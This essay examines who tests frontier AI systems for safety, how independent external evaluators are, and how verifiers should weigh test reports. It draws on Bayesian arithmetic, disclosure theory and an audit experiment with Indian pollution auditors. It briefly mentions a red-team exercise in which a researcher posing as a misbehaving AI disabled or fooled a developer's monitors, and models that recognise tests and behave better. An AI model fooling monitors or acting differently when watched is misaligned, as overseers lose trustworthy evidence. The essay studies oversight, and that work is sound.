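# External evaluators and internal red teams as sources of AI safety evidence, and who checks them

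## Who tests AI systems for safety, and what independence means

AI safety evaluation means testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for harmful behaviour, such as lying to users or going beyond the task they set. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, run these tests in-house. Outside organisations also test these systems, but there are only a few dozen such organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. They usually depend on the developer for early access to the model, and often for much else.

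A verifier is anyone who must decide how far to believe a safety claim, such as a regulator, a company's board, a customer or an auditor. Verifiers ran none of the tests themselves, and they mostly get to read system cards, which are developers' own safety reports on their models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the adoption of such documents uneven, and NPR found that system cards can give little detail about how the developer reached its results.

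### One claim, from test to reader

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves), reviewed that part of the report (METR, 2026).

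Anthropic gathered evidence, including a survey on the use of its model, and its staff interpreted the answers as support for a low estimate of risk. The company then decided what to publish and what to show METR privately. METR's reviewers read both the published and private material and judged, in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. They objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the level of detail in its questions, and pointed to earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from similar surveys.

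This does not show that the risk was high. Anthropic's conclusion may be both true and badly supported, and a verifier who reads only one of the two documents will miss that.

The claim was also limited to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so METR noted that neither the claim nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. That limit is easily lost in a summary such as "Claude is low-risk", which would be wrong. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *FLARE-AI*, where they surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, and people reach them through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. A developer needs those details to fix a flaw, yet most of the 12 systems either collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

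A claim can go wrong in at least four places: the test, the interpretation of the results, the choice of what to publish, and how readers understand it. The choice of tester matters for the first three.

### The parties, and why the labels blur

An internal red team is a group of a developer's own staff who try to make its system fail or misbehave. An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the developer's systems or reviews its safety practices. Evaluation is called first-party when the developer does the testing itself, second-party when it hires a contractor to do it, and third-party when a body independent of the developer does it.

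In practice, people use "third-party" for nearly any work that involves an outsider, and occasionally for work that involves none. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three functions of third-party assessment: confirming the developer's own work, testing its claims by different methods, and supplementing its staff with outside expertise. In the third, outsiders design tests for the developer's internal use, which is second-party work under the definitions above. The Forum also allows that an open-ended assessment may involve internal assessors who are "sufficiently independent" of the teams running the main tests. Under the same definitions, their work is first-party, however good it is.

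Financial ties can also make it unclear whether an evaluator is independent. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, promoting its AI tools to large firms, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. A developer can also limit an outside evaluator's independence by controlling whether it publishes its findings. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, needs Anthropic's permission before it publishes the narrow reviews it carries out there, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

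*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as piloting "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". METR added that it did not yet have the formal arrangements and access commitments that it thought third-party evaluators should have.

### Five parts of independence

Calling an evaluator "independent" hides the fact that it can be independent in one respect and not in another. It helps to ask five separate questions:

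1. Who pays the evaluator?
2. Who chooses it?
3. Who sets the scope of the test and the access?
4. Who controls publication?
5. Who employed the evaluator's staff before, and who might employ them afterwards?

Payment is an obvious test of an evaluator's independence, but developers can also support evaluators without giving them money. Although METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several labs also provide free access for research even when no evaluation is under way. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR wrote that the free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies."

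An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still have donors with a stake in one. In September 2026 the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares held by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund two philanthropic bodies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that both support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays the allegation and states that Protos had not checked it. Moskovitz has said that his foundation holds all the shares and that he doesn't benefit from them personally. METR's published list of supporters names neither body, but it includes pooled funds and ends with "many others", so it doesn't show whether either body supports METR.

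Developers mostly choose their own evaluators. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law requires third-party evaluation of the kind or extent that critics want. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. This matters even if a developer never drops an evaluator over a bad report, because the evaluator knows the developer could.

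Scope, access and time determine what a test can find. The UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the freedom to choose which risks to test for as part of what makes an outside evaluator legitimate. NPR reported, citing SecureBio's own disclosure, that SecureBio had agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. The disclosure follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for evaluations, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

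UK AISI describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, which involve some manual work, take the same time. Intensive testing by human experts can take several weeks, and UK AISI would reserve it for large jumps in capability or worrying earlier results. An evaluator with two weeks' notice could therefore run either of the quicker tiers, but wouldn't have time for expert testing if the quick tests turned up something alarming.

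Developers' control over publication varies. For METR's Frontier Risk Report of 2026, four developers could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to a METR summary. That is much less control than requiring METR to get permission to publish at all. Confidentiality can also limit outside checks before any editing starts. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but if an engagement never leads to a report, a verifier may have no way of knowing that it happened.

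The last part, staff, is the hardest to fix. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded the group that became METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR has disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs, which suggests that evaluators and developers compete to hire the same people. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies. He is likely right, and a rule barring all such people would leave few qualified evaluators. Disclosure and a policy on who may work on what, which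 METR now has, seem to be about as much as one can ask for at present.

### The main evaluators

Seven organisations come up again and again in published evaluations. They differ a good deal in who keeps them running.

| Evaluator | Type | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| METR | US nonprofit; tests what AI agents can do and whether developers could lose control of them | Donations, including new commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026; a small contract with the European AI Office; free tokens from developers |
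| Apollo Research | Research group that began as a nonprofit project; tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend | Philanthropic grants at the start |
| Transluce | US nonprofit research lab | Philanthropic donations |
| Redwood Research | US nonprofit; studies the risk of losing control of AI systems | Philanthropic grants |
| Irregular | Private security company | Investors and paying clients, AI developers among them |
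| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Government body, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 | UK public money |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government body within the Department of Commerce | US federal money |

METR announced the $71 million in its *Updates* on 14 August 2026. The figure counts commitments rather than cash in hand, but it is still large for this field. Two years earlier, METR's share of a grant through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding initiative, was about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Funding isn't METR's only constraint, since Barnes has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers. Donations to METR also don't resolve the broader question of who pays for a whole ecosystem of evaluators, which Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University,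 raised in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

Public funding takes the developer out of the first of the five questions but helps less with the others. UK AISI works with companies to test models before release, so it too needs their cooperation. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs philanthropic money, notes that CAISI, UK AISI and the EU's AI Office must subcontract or rely on outside expertise to carry out their basic mandates. The field is small enough that UK AISI is also one of METR's funders. By contrast, when a developer hires Irregular, the resulting tests are second-party evaluation in the strict sense, however good they are.

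### Three levels of access

An evaluator could fully meet all five parts of independence by buying an ordinary subscription and telling the developer nothing, but it would learn rather little. The evidence an independent evaluator can gather depends on its access, which comes at roughly three levels.

At the lowest level of access, the evaluator can only give the model inputs and read its outputs. It can still refine its prompts, try to break the safeguards, or build software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. If nothing bad turns up, the model may lack the dangerous ability, may have it and refuse to show it, or may have recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour. The evaluator often can't tell which from the outputs alone. UK AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out anything close to the most a model can do.

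The next level is access to the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour), the calculations inside it as it runs, and the ability to train it further. The chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, is a borderline case because it is an output that ordinary users may not see in full. METR says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to the chain of thought of internal models during the Frontier Risk Report. With this kind of access, an evaluator can begin to tell whether a model is unable to do a task or unwilling to do it. Sometimes an evaluator can do this with fewer resources by testing a different version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using one with limited safety training to test underlying ability.

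The third level gives evaluators access to the developer's internal documents, incident records and monitoring software, and to staff who can answer questions. Some claims can be tested only with this access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Querying a chatbot would not have revealed this weakness, because it was in the company's software rather than the model.

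Evaluators do not always gain these levels of access in order. For its review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, none of which requires access to a model's weights. Access to staff also depends on whether they feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and cites violations of its rules on sensitive information, CNBC reported.

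Developers have a real argument for limiting evaluators' access. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, with protection for training data and model weights, and evaluators do get attacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But someone has to decide what information is necessary, and so far that has mostly been the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

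### Weight, provenance and audit

A verifier reading a system card has to decide how much a result should change their mind, given who produced it and what the testers could see. A developer's own tests deserve some weight because internal teams know their systems better than any outsider does, but nobody's tests justify complete confidence. UK AISI considered the science too young for even independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

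Weighing a result requires knowing who produced it, when, how, and on which version of which system. Knowing who produced it is a start, but the METR review shows how much depends on the exact model and the exact document. Even a complete record still has to be checked. To audit it, an outsider would need enough evidence to establish that the test took place as reported, that a repeat would give a similar result, and that the published conclusion follows from the result.

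## How much a test report should change a verifier's mind

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and then reads a report by testers who found no sign of it. How far the estimate should fall depends on how likely the verifier would have been to read the same report if the model did have the ability. The testers might have missed it, or they might have found it and the developer might have withheld the finding. If either was very likely, the estimate should hardly change.

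A verifier can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much a test report should change their mind. The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that there is a problem divided by the probability that there isn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The verifier multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting this report if the problem exists, divided by the probability of getting it if the problem doesn't exist. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

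### The formulas for clean and adverse reports

A clean report is one that finds no problem, and an adverse report is one that finds a problem. Three numbers determine the likelihood ratio for each:

- Sensitivity, *s*, is the probability that a test finds a problem that is really there.
- The false-positive rate, *f*, is the probability that a test finds a problem that isn't there.
- The disclosure probability, *r*, is the probability that a finding of a problem reaches the verifier.

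If the problem exists, the verifier gets an adverse report only when the testers find it and the finding gets out, which has probability *s·r*. Otherwise the verifier gets a clean report, with probability 1 − *s·r*. If the problem doesn't exist, the same reasoning gives *f·r* for an adverse report and 1 − *f·r* for a clean one. So:

- A clean report multiplies the odds of a problem by (1 − *s·r*)/(1 − *f·r*).
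- An adverse report multiplies them by (*s·r*)/(*f·r*), which is *s/f*.

Once a verifier has an adverse report, how easily the developer could have suppressed it should not affect how much the verifier changes its mind, because the probability of disclosure cancels out of the calculation.

That cancellation holds only if developers suppress true and false findings at the same rate, which they may not. Adverse reports become more believable if a developer investigates its alarms and drops the false ones, and less believable if it lets minor false alarms through and holds back the real findings. With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, an adverse report normally multiplies the odds by 16. If only 20% of true findings are published but 80% of false ones are, it multiplies them by 4.

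Test results can go undisclosed without anyone lying. An evaluator may lack permission to publish, or a developer may issue a system card that lists only the unremarkable results. In both cases, the verifier sees what looks like a clean report.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the clean-report ratio for the case where every finding is reported (*r* = 1). It follows that an attack's success rate is a poor measure of what the attack can prove. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure cuts those odds by only a third.

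### A worked example

The values below are hypothetical. The internal red team knows the system well, so it finds 80% of real problems, but only half of its findings reach the verifier. The external evaluator has less access and finds 50%, but nearly all of its findings reach the verifier. Both raise false alarms 5% of the time, and the verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a real problem.

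| Who tested | *s* | *f* | *r* | Probability of a problem after a clean report | After an adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 13% | 80% |
| External evaluator | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 12% | 71% |
| External evaluator with the insiders' sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 6% | 80% |

For the internal team's clean report, the ratio is (1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.025), or about 0.62. That lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.154, a probability of 13%.

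Clean reports from the two teams are worth almost the same, even though the teams are very different. When false alarms are rare, the ratio for a clean report is close to 1 − *s·r*, so the report's value depends roughly on the probability that the team finds a problem times the probability that it can tell the verifier. The products here are 0.40 and 0.475. The smaller factor limits the product. Even if the internal team never missed anything, a disclosure probability of 0.5 would leave the verifier's estimated probability of a problem at 11%. Even if the external evaluator were completely free to publish, its clean report would leave that estimate at about 12%, because its tests miss half of all problems.

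Giving the external evaluator enough access to match the internal team's sensitivity would get to 6%, and so would giving the internal team the external evaluator's freedom to report. Better access can therefore matter as much as independence, and it may be reasonable for an evaluator to give up some control over publication to get it. If the evaluator's sensitivity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its clean reports are stronger evidence than before as long as its disclosure probability stays above about 0.58. However, a verifier can more easily see that an evaluator had that access than judge what it was free to publish.

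The developer pays the internal team's salaries, which is a reason to discount the team's clean reports but not its adverse ones. When the team does report a problem and the verifier learns of it, the report is strong evidence, and in this example it is stronger than the same finding from an external evaluator.

That comparison relies on both teams having the same false-positive rate. The rate matters far more for adverse reports than for clean ones. Doubling the external evaluator's rate to 10% would cut the probability after its adverse report from 71% to 56%. Doubling the internal team's rate would barely change the 13% probability after its clean report.

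### Sensitivity falls when the problem is rare

A team's sensitivity depends on the problem it is looking for. Kaur's calculations for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, show how quickly sensitivity can fall as harmful answers become rarer. If a model gives a harmful answer to one such request in 100, there is a more than 99% chance that the test will produce at least one harmful answer. That chance, which is the test's sensitivity, falls to about 41% at one in 1,000 and about 5% at one in 10,000.

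If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur argues that developers should publish that bound instead of just reporting that they saw no harmful outputs. A rate of one in 174 may be acceptable for occasional rudeness from a chatbot, but it is too high for help with a biological weapon.

Kaur also finds that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a run with one failure, which seems to contradict the value of adverse reports in the worked example. The calculation compares a model with a given harm rate to one with half that rate. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful output. But at that rate both results are evidence for the safer model, because the riskier one would produce about five harmful outputs on average. The run with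 one harmful output is stronger evidence when the harm rate is below about one in 750, and at one in 10,000 it provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean run. An adverse report should therefore give the number of failures and the number of attempts, since one bad output in a long run may be a fairly good result.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

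Developers could measure sensitivity with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. They would run the red team's procedure on it repeatedly and record how often the ability showed up. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. The rate could still overstate sensitivity if the model under test recognises that it is being tested and behaves better, while the reference model doesn't.

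### Two reports on the same model

If two tests err independently, the verifier can multiply their ratios. In the example, clean reports from both the internal team and the external evaluator would lower the probability to about 8%. If the internal report is clean and the external one is adverse, the ratios are 0.62 and 10, and the probability is 61%, only ten points lower than it would be with the external report alone.

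The external evaluator and the internal team work independently, in the sense used here, only if their errors are unrelated. If the problem exists, the external evaluator must be equally likely to miss it whether or not the internal team missed it. If the problem doesn't exist, the external evaluator must be equally likely to raise a false alarm whether or not the internal team raised one. The same must hold for decisions to withhold findings. Two organisations with no financial or personal ties can still fail this condition, for example because they used the same prompts or because the model recognised that it was being tested both times.

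In the extreme case, a second external evaluator reuses the first one's tests and gets the same results. Suppose both have *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.95. The first clean report lowers the probability to 12.1%. A verifier who treats the second report as independent will multiply again and get 7%. But the second evaluator could not have found anything the first one missed. Its report rules out only the small chance that the first evaluator found a problem and didn't report it, so the correct figure is 11.7%. The error is larger for adverse reports. Two independent ones would raise the probability to 96%, while two based on the same tests leave it at 71%.

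Reusing tests can still be worthwhile when the original testers weren't free to report. Suppose an outside reviewer runs no tests but reads all of the internal team's raw results, and can report what they show with a probability of 0.95. A finding stays hidden only if the developer and the reviewer both withhold it. If they decide independently, the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. A clean report from this reviewer lowers the verifier's estimate from 13% to about 5%, a larger drop than a fresh test by the weaker external evaluator would produce. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was broadly similar, since METR examined evidence that Anthropic had gathered. A reviewer's report is this informative only if the reviewer sees all the results. If the developer chooses what to show, it can hide findings from the reviewer just as it can from the verifier.

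Most real cases lie between full independence and full overlap. Kaur adjusts for related prompts within one benchmark using a correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of prompts in each related group, such as variants of one template, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of prompts is about 29% of the actual number. Kaur warns that this is an approximation. It doesn't directly correct for overlapping reports, but the same kind of overcounting occurs when several evaluators draw on one test set.

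Testers can also overcount trials within one red-team exercise. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, each building on the reply to the last, has run one trial in Kaur's terms. An independent repeat would start from scratch with a different tester or random seed. Published counts can be ambiguous too. Anthropic reported four problem cases among 328 prompts in its documentation for Claude 2, an early model, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can estimate how many prompts cause trouble, but not what share of all 1,640 responses were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

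Before multiplying the likelihood ratios from several reports, a verifier has to know which tests each report rests on, or the same test may be counted twice. Identifiers that tie results to their source can expose this double counting.

### When silence is bad news

Often the verifier gets no report. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, makes the classic argument that silence should then count against whoever is silent. His example is a salesman who knows several facts about a product and wants to sell as much of it as possible. He can show or hide each fact but can't lie about it, and the buyer knows all this.

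For example, four developers might have test results that imply risks of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. If all of them stay silent, a verifier who can't tell them apart assumes the average, about 19%. The developers at 5% and 10% would look better if they published, so they do. The average of the remaining two is 30%, which gives the developer at 20% a reason to publish too. Only the developer at 40% is still silent, so the verifier can infer its risk from its silence.

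Milgrom's own proof is more general. The salesman can always show everything, so he hides facts only if this leaves the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. The buyer's estimates are therefore never lower than they would be with all the facts. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy must be right on average, so the estimates can't be too high in some cases without being too low in others. They must equal the full-disclosure estimates in every case, which means the buyer's extreme suspicion forces the salesman to reveal everything that matters.

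If this worked for AI companies, verifiers could assume the worst about anything missing from a system card, and would hardly need outside evaluators to bring bad results into the open. But Milgrom says the buyer must be able to check statements such as "I have reported everything I know." He notes that one could drop this assumption by making the number of facts the salesman holds random and uncheckable, and leaves that case aside. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used a version of that case to study why company managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts. In his model, the manager may have no information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who knows nothing.

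A developer can hide in the same way if the verifier doesn't know whether it ran a test. Suppose it runs one with probability *t*, publishes a clean result and says nothing about an adverse one. Silence then multiplies the odds of a problem by (1 − *t* + *t·s*)/(1 − *t* + *t·f*). With the internal team's values and the same 20% starting point:

- If the verifier knows the test took place (*t* = 1), silence raises the probability to 80%, exactly as an adverse report would.
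- If there is an even chance that it took place, silence raises the probability to 30%.
- If there is a one in ten chance, it raises the probability to about 21%.

Knowing that a test took place can thus be nearly as informative as seeing its result. This is a good reason to record every test publicly, including METR's most confidential ones, before anyone knows the result. Even then, an unpublished result wouldn't always be a bad one. A developer might withhold a detailed biology result because publishing it would help an attacker. Verifiers could reliably treat silence as a sign of a bad result only if the developer had a way to disclose the outcome without the dangerous details.

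### Reports that show only the best results

Developers can also publish some results and leave out others. In Milgrom's model, a buyer has time for only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown. It is sensible to read a system card with ten good results the same way, but a verifier usually doesn't know how many tests the developer ran, whereas Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts there are.

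Hand-picked results can be more informative than the same number of random ones. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compare a random sample with the best results from a larger one, treating each result as the true quality plus random noise. If the noise is normally distributed, extreme luck is rare and the best results from a large sample cluster closely together. A reader who allows for the selection by requiring higher results then makes fewer mistakes than with random results, and can learn the true quality as the larger sample grows without limit. If the noise is exponential, extreme luck is common enough that the best results become less precise, and selection harms the reader. Even with normal noise, dropping all results below some level harms the reader, unlike picking the best ones.

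A verifier can judge how strong a reported result must be to be convincing only if they know, or correctly anticipate, how many results the sender had to choose from and how the noise is distributed. A verifier who sees the best of 50 runs and thinks it is the only run will be badly misled, whatever the distribution.

*Persuasion Bias in Science*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017), examines what happens when the reader does allow for selection. In its simplest case, an untreated patient is equally likely to score 0 or 1, and in each of two cities a treatment is equally likely to add 0 or 1 to that score. A researcher treats one patient in each city and reports only the higher score, which raises the chance of reporting the top score of 2 from 25% to 44%. After seeing a 2, a reader who knows about the selection estimates the average effect across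 the two cities at 0.71, compared with 0.75 if the researcher had treated only one patient and reported the result.

That small difference can hurt both sides. If the reader should approve the treatment only when its expected effect is above 0.73, the top score from an honest trial is enough to justify approval, but no selected score is high enough. The researcher then can't win approval, and the reader has to turn down treatments that an honest trial would have supported. Both would be better off if the researcher could commit to reporting everything. An AI developer with a strict regulator could be in the same position, which would give it a selfish reason to let an outside evaluator publish whatever it finds.

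Real readers may not be so careful, and then the developer has less reason to bind itself. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in a paper whose main title is also *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested a related model of sample selection in the laboratory. Participants playing researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicts, but those playing evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate, whereas in theory a sceptical evaluator sometimes makes them worse off. The most likely explanation is that the evaluators didn't raise their standard of evidence enough.

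### When nobody knows the numbers

One objection to this arithmetic is that no verifier knows *s* or *r*. Developers rarely publish the sensitivity of their tests, and a developer that withholds half its findings won't say so. Choosing 0.8 and 0.5 may just make a guess look like a calculation.

The objection gets some support from people who have tried this kind of calculation on a real case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Two of them weighed the evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. They found that this forced them to examine the evidence from different angles,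 but that the outputs "were not directly useful." They still recommend the exercise to reviewers who have time for it.

But a verifier can often do without exact values. Suppose the internal team's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9 and its disclosure probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A clean report then leaves the probability of a problem between 7% and 18%. For an external evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.3 to 0.7 and a disclosure probability of at least 0.9, the range is 7% to 16%. These ranges overlap too much to tell which clean report is stronger evidence. An adverse report from either team, however, would at least double the initial 20% probability of a problem, even if the false-positive rate were as high as 10%.

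Whether such ranges are good enough depends on the decision. Kaur sets the standard of evidence by comparing how bad it would be to deploy an unsafe model with how bad an unnecessary delay would be. If the first is 100 times worse, the verifier should accept deployment only when the odds of a problem are at most 1 to 100. No single clean report in the ranges above brings the odds close to that limit, so the verifier should reject deployment, and better estimates within those ranges won't change that. If an unsafe deployment is only ten times worse, the limit is a probability of about 9%, which falls inside both ranges. The objection is strong in that case, because the decision depends on numbers that the verifier doesn't have.

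Sometimes one number is enough to limit how much a report should change a verifier's mind. If the verifier is confident that at most half of an internal team's findings are disclosed, a clean report can at most halve the odds, however skilled the team is. The starting 20% is also uncertain, but two verifiers who disagree about it can still agree on the ratio by which a report should change their odds.

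For the internal team, uncertainty about disclosure matters more than uncertainty about sensitivity. With sensitivity held at 0.8, raising the disclosure probability from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the result of a clean report from 17% to 9%, while varying sensitivity across its whole range changes it by only about three points. For the external evaluator, uncertainty about sensitivity matters more. The verifier should therefore ask the developer what happens to its red team's bad findings and who can block them, and ask the external evaluator how often its tests have caught a known problem.

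## Experiments on whether auditors tell the truth and find what is there

Developers' and evaluators' statements about how much they disclose and how well they detect flaws also need checking, and experiments are a better guide. To test honesty, economists and psychologists have randomly varied who hires or pays an auditor and measured how the reports changed. AI researchers have planted flaws in models and recorded which auditors found them. The honesty experiments come from outside AI, and the largest is about factory pollution.

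### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant picks and pays its own private audit firm. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test different audit rules over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories, to the new rules. The other 240 kept the old ones.

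Under the old system, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, stopped firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers before the experiment that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

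The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it. An auditor therefore gained nothing from a reputation for leniency.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. This covered the cost of honest measurement, and it didn't depend on the result.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a backcheck, but the visits were unannounced.
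4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the bottom quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants audited under the old rules. They hadn't warned the auditors that this might happen, and the regulator never saw the results. These checks let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under each set of rules.

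Under the old rules, 56% of the backcheck readings were within the legal limits. The auditors' readings for the same plants and pollutants were within the limits 29 percentage points more often. The gap was widest for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the particulate limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The backchecks found 59% of plants over the limit and 19% in that band. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

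The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't end them. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Across all pollutants, excess compliance nearly disappeared for air but fell only from 27 to about 11 points for water.

Part of the gap under the old rules may have an innocent explanation, since plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, whereas backchecks were unannounced. That doesn't easily explain why so many readings sat just under the limit, or why audits cost less than taking the measurements. Duflo and colleagues expect that plants with honest auditors had more reason to clean up for the visit. If so, the experiment understates how much reporting improved.

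The most important result for AI evaluation is that the same audit firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant hadn't chosen or paid it. This result comes from firms that worked under both sets of rules at once (9 of 42 firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). So the new rules didn't work just by attracting more honest firms. A stricter comparison of each firm's work under the two systems, which first subtracts the backcheck reading from each audit reading, found a difference in the same direction. But it has far fewer readings, and the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

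### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show which parts of the package had an effect. Every plant in the treatment group got all of them, because the sample was too small to test each part separately.

Accuracy pay started a year after the other new rules, so the timing gives some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when accuracy pay began. Duflo and colleagues read this as a sign that the money made auditors more accurate. That is plausible, but it assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time, which the random assignment doesn't guarantee.

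The evidence on backchecks is weaker. Late in the experiment, firms with a recently backchecked client reported more accurately at plants under the old rules. They may have realised that someone could check their work there too.

For the rest, the paper relies on economic reasoning. Higher pay without backchecks would let auditors keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. Backchecks without random assignment would let plants hire the most lenient auditors. Random assignment at the old price wouldn't pay auditors enough to cover the measurements. I find no gap in this reasoning that would make any one part sufficient alone, but it is an argument, not an experimental result.

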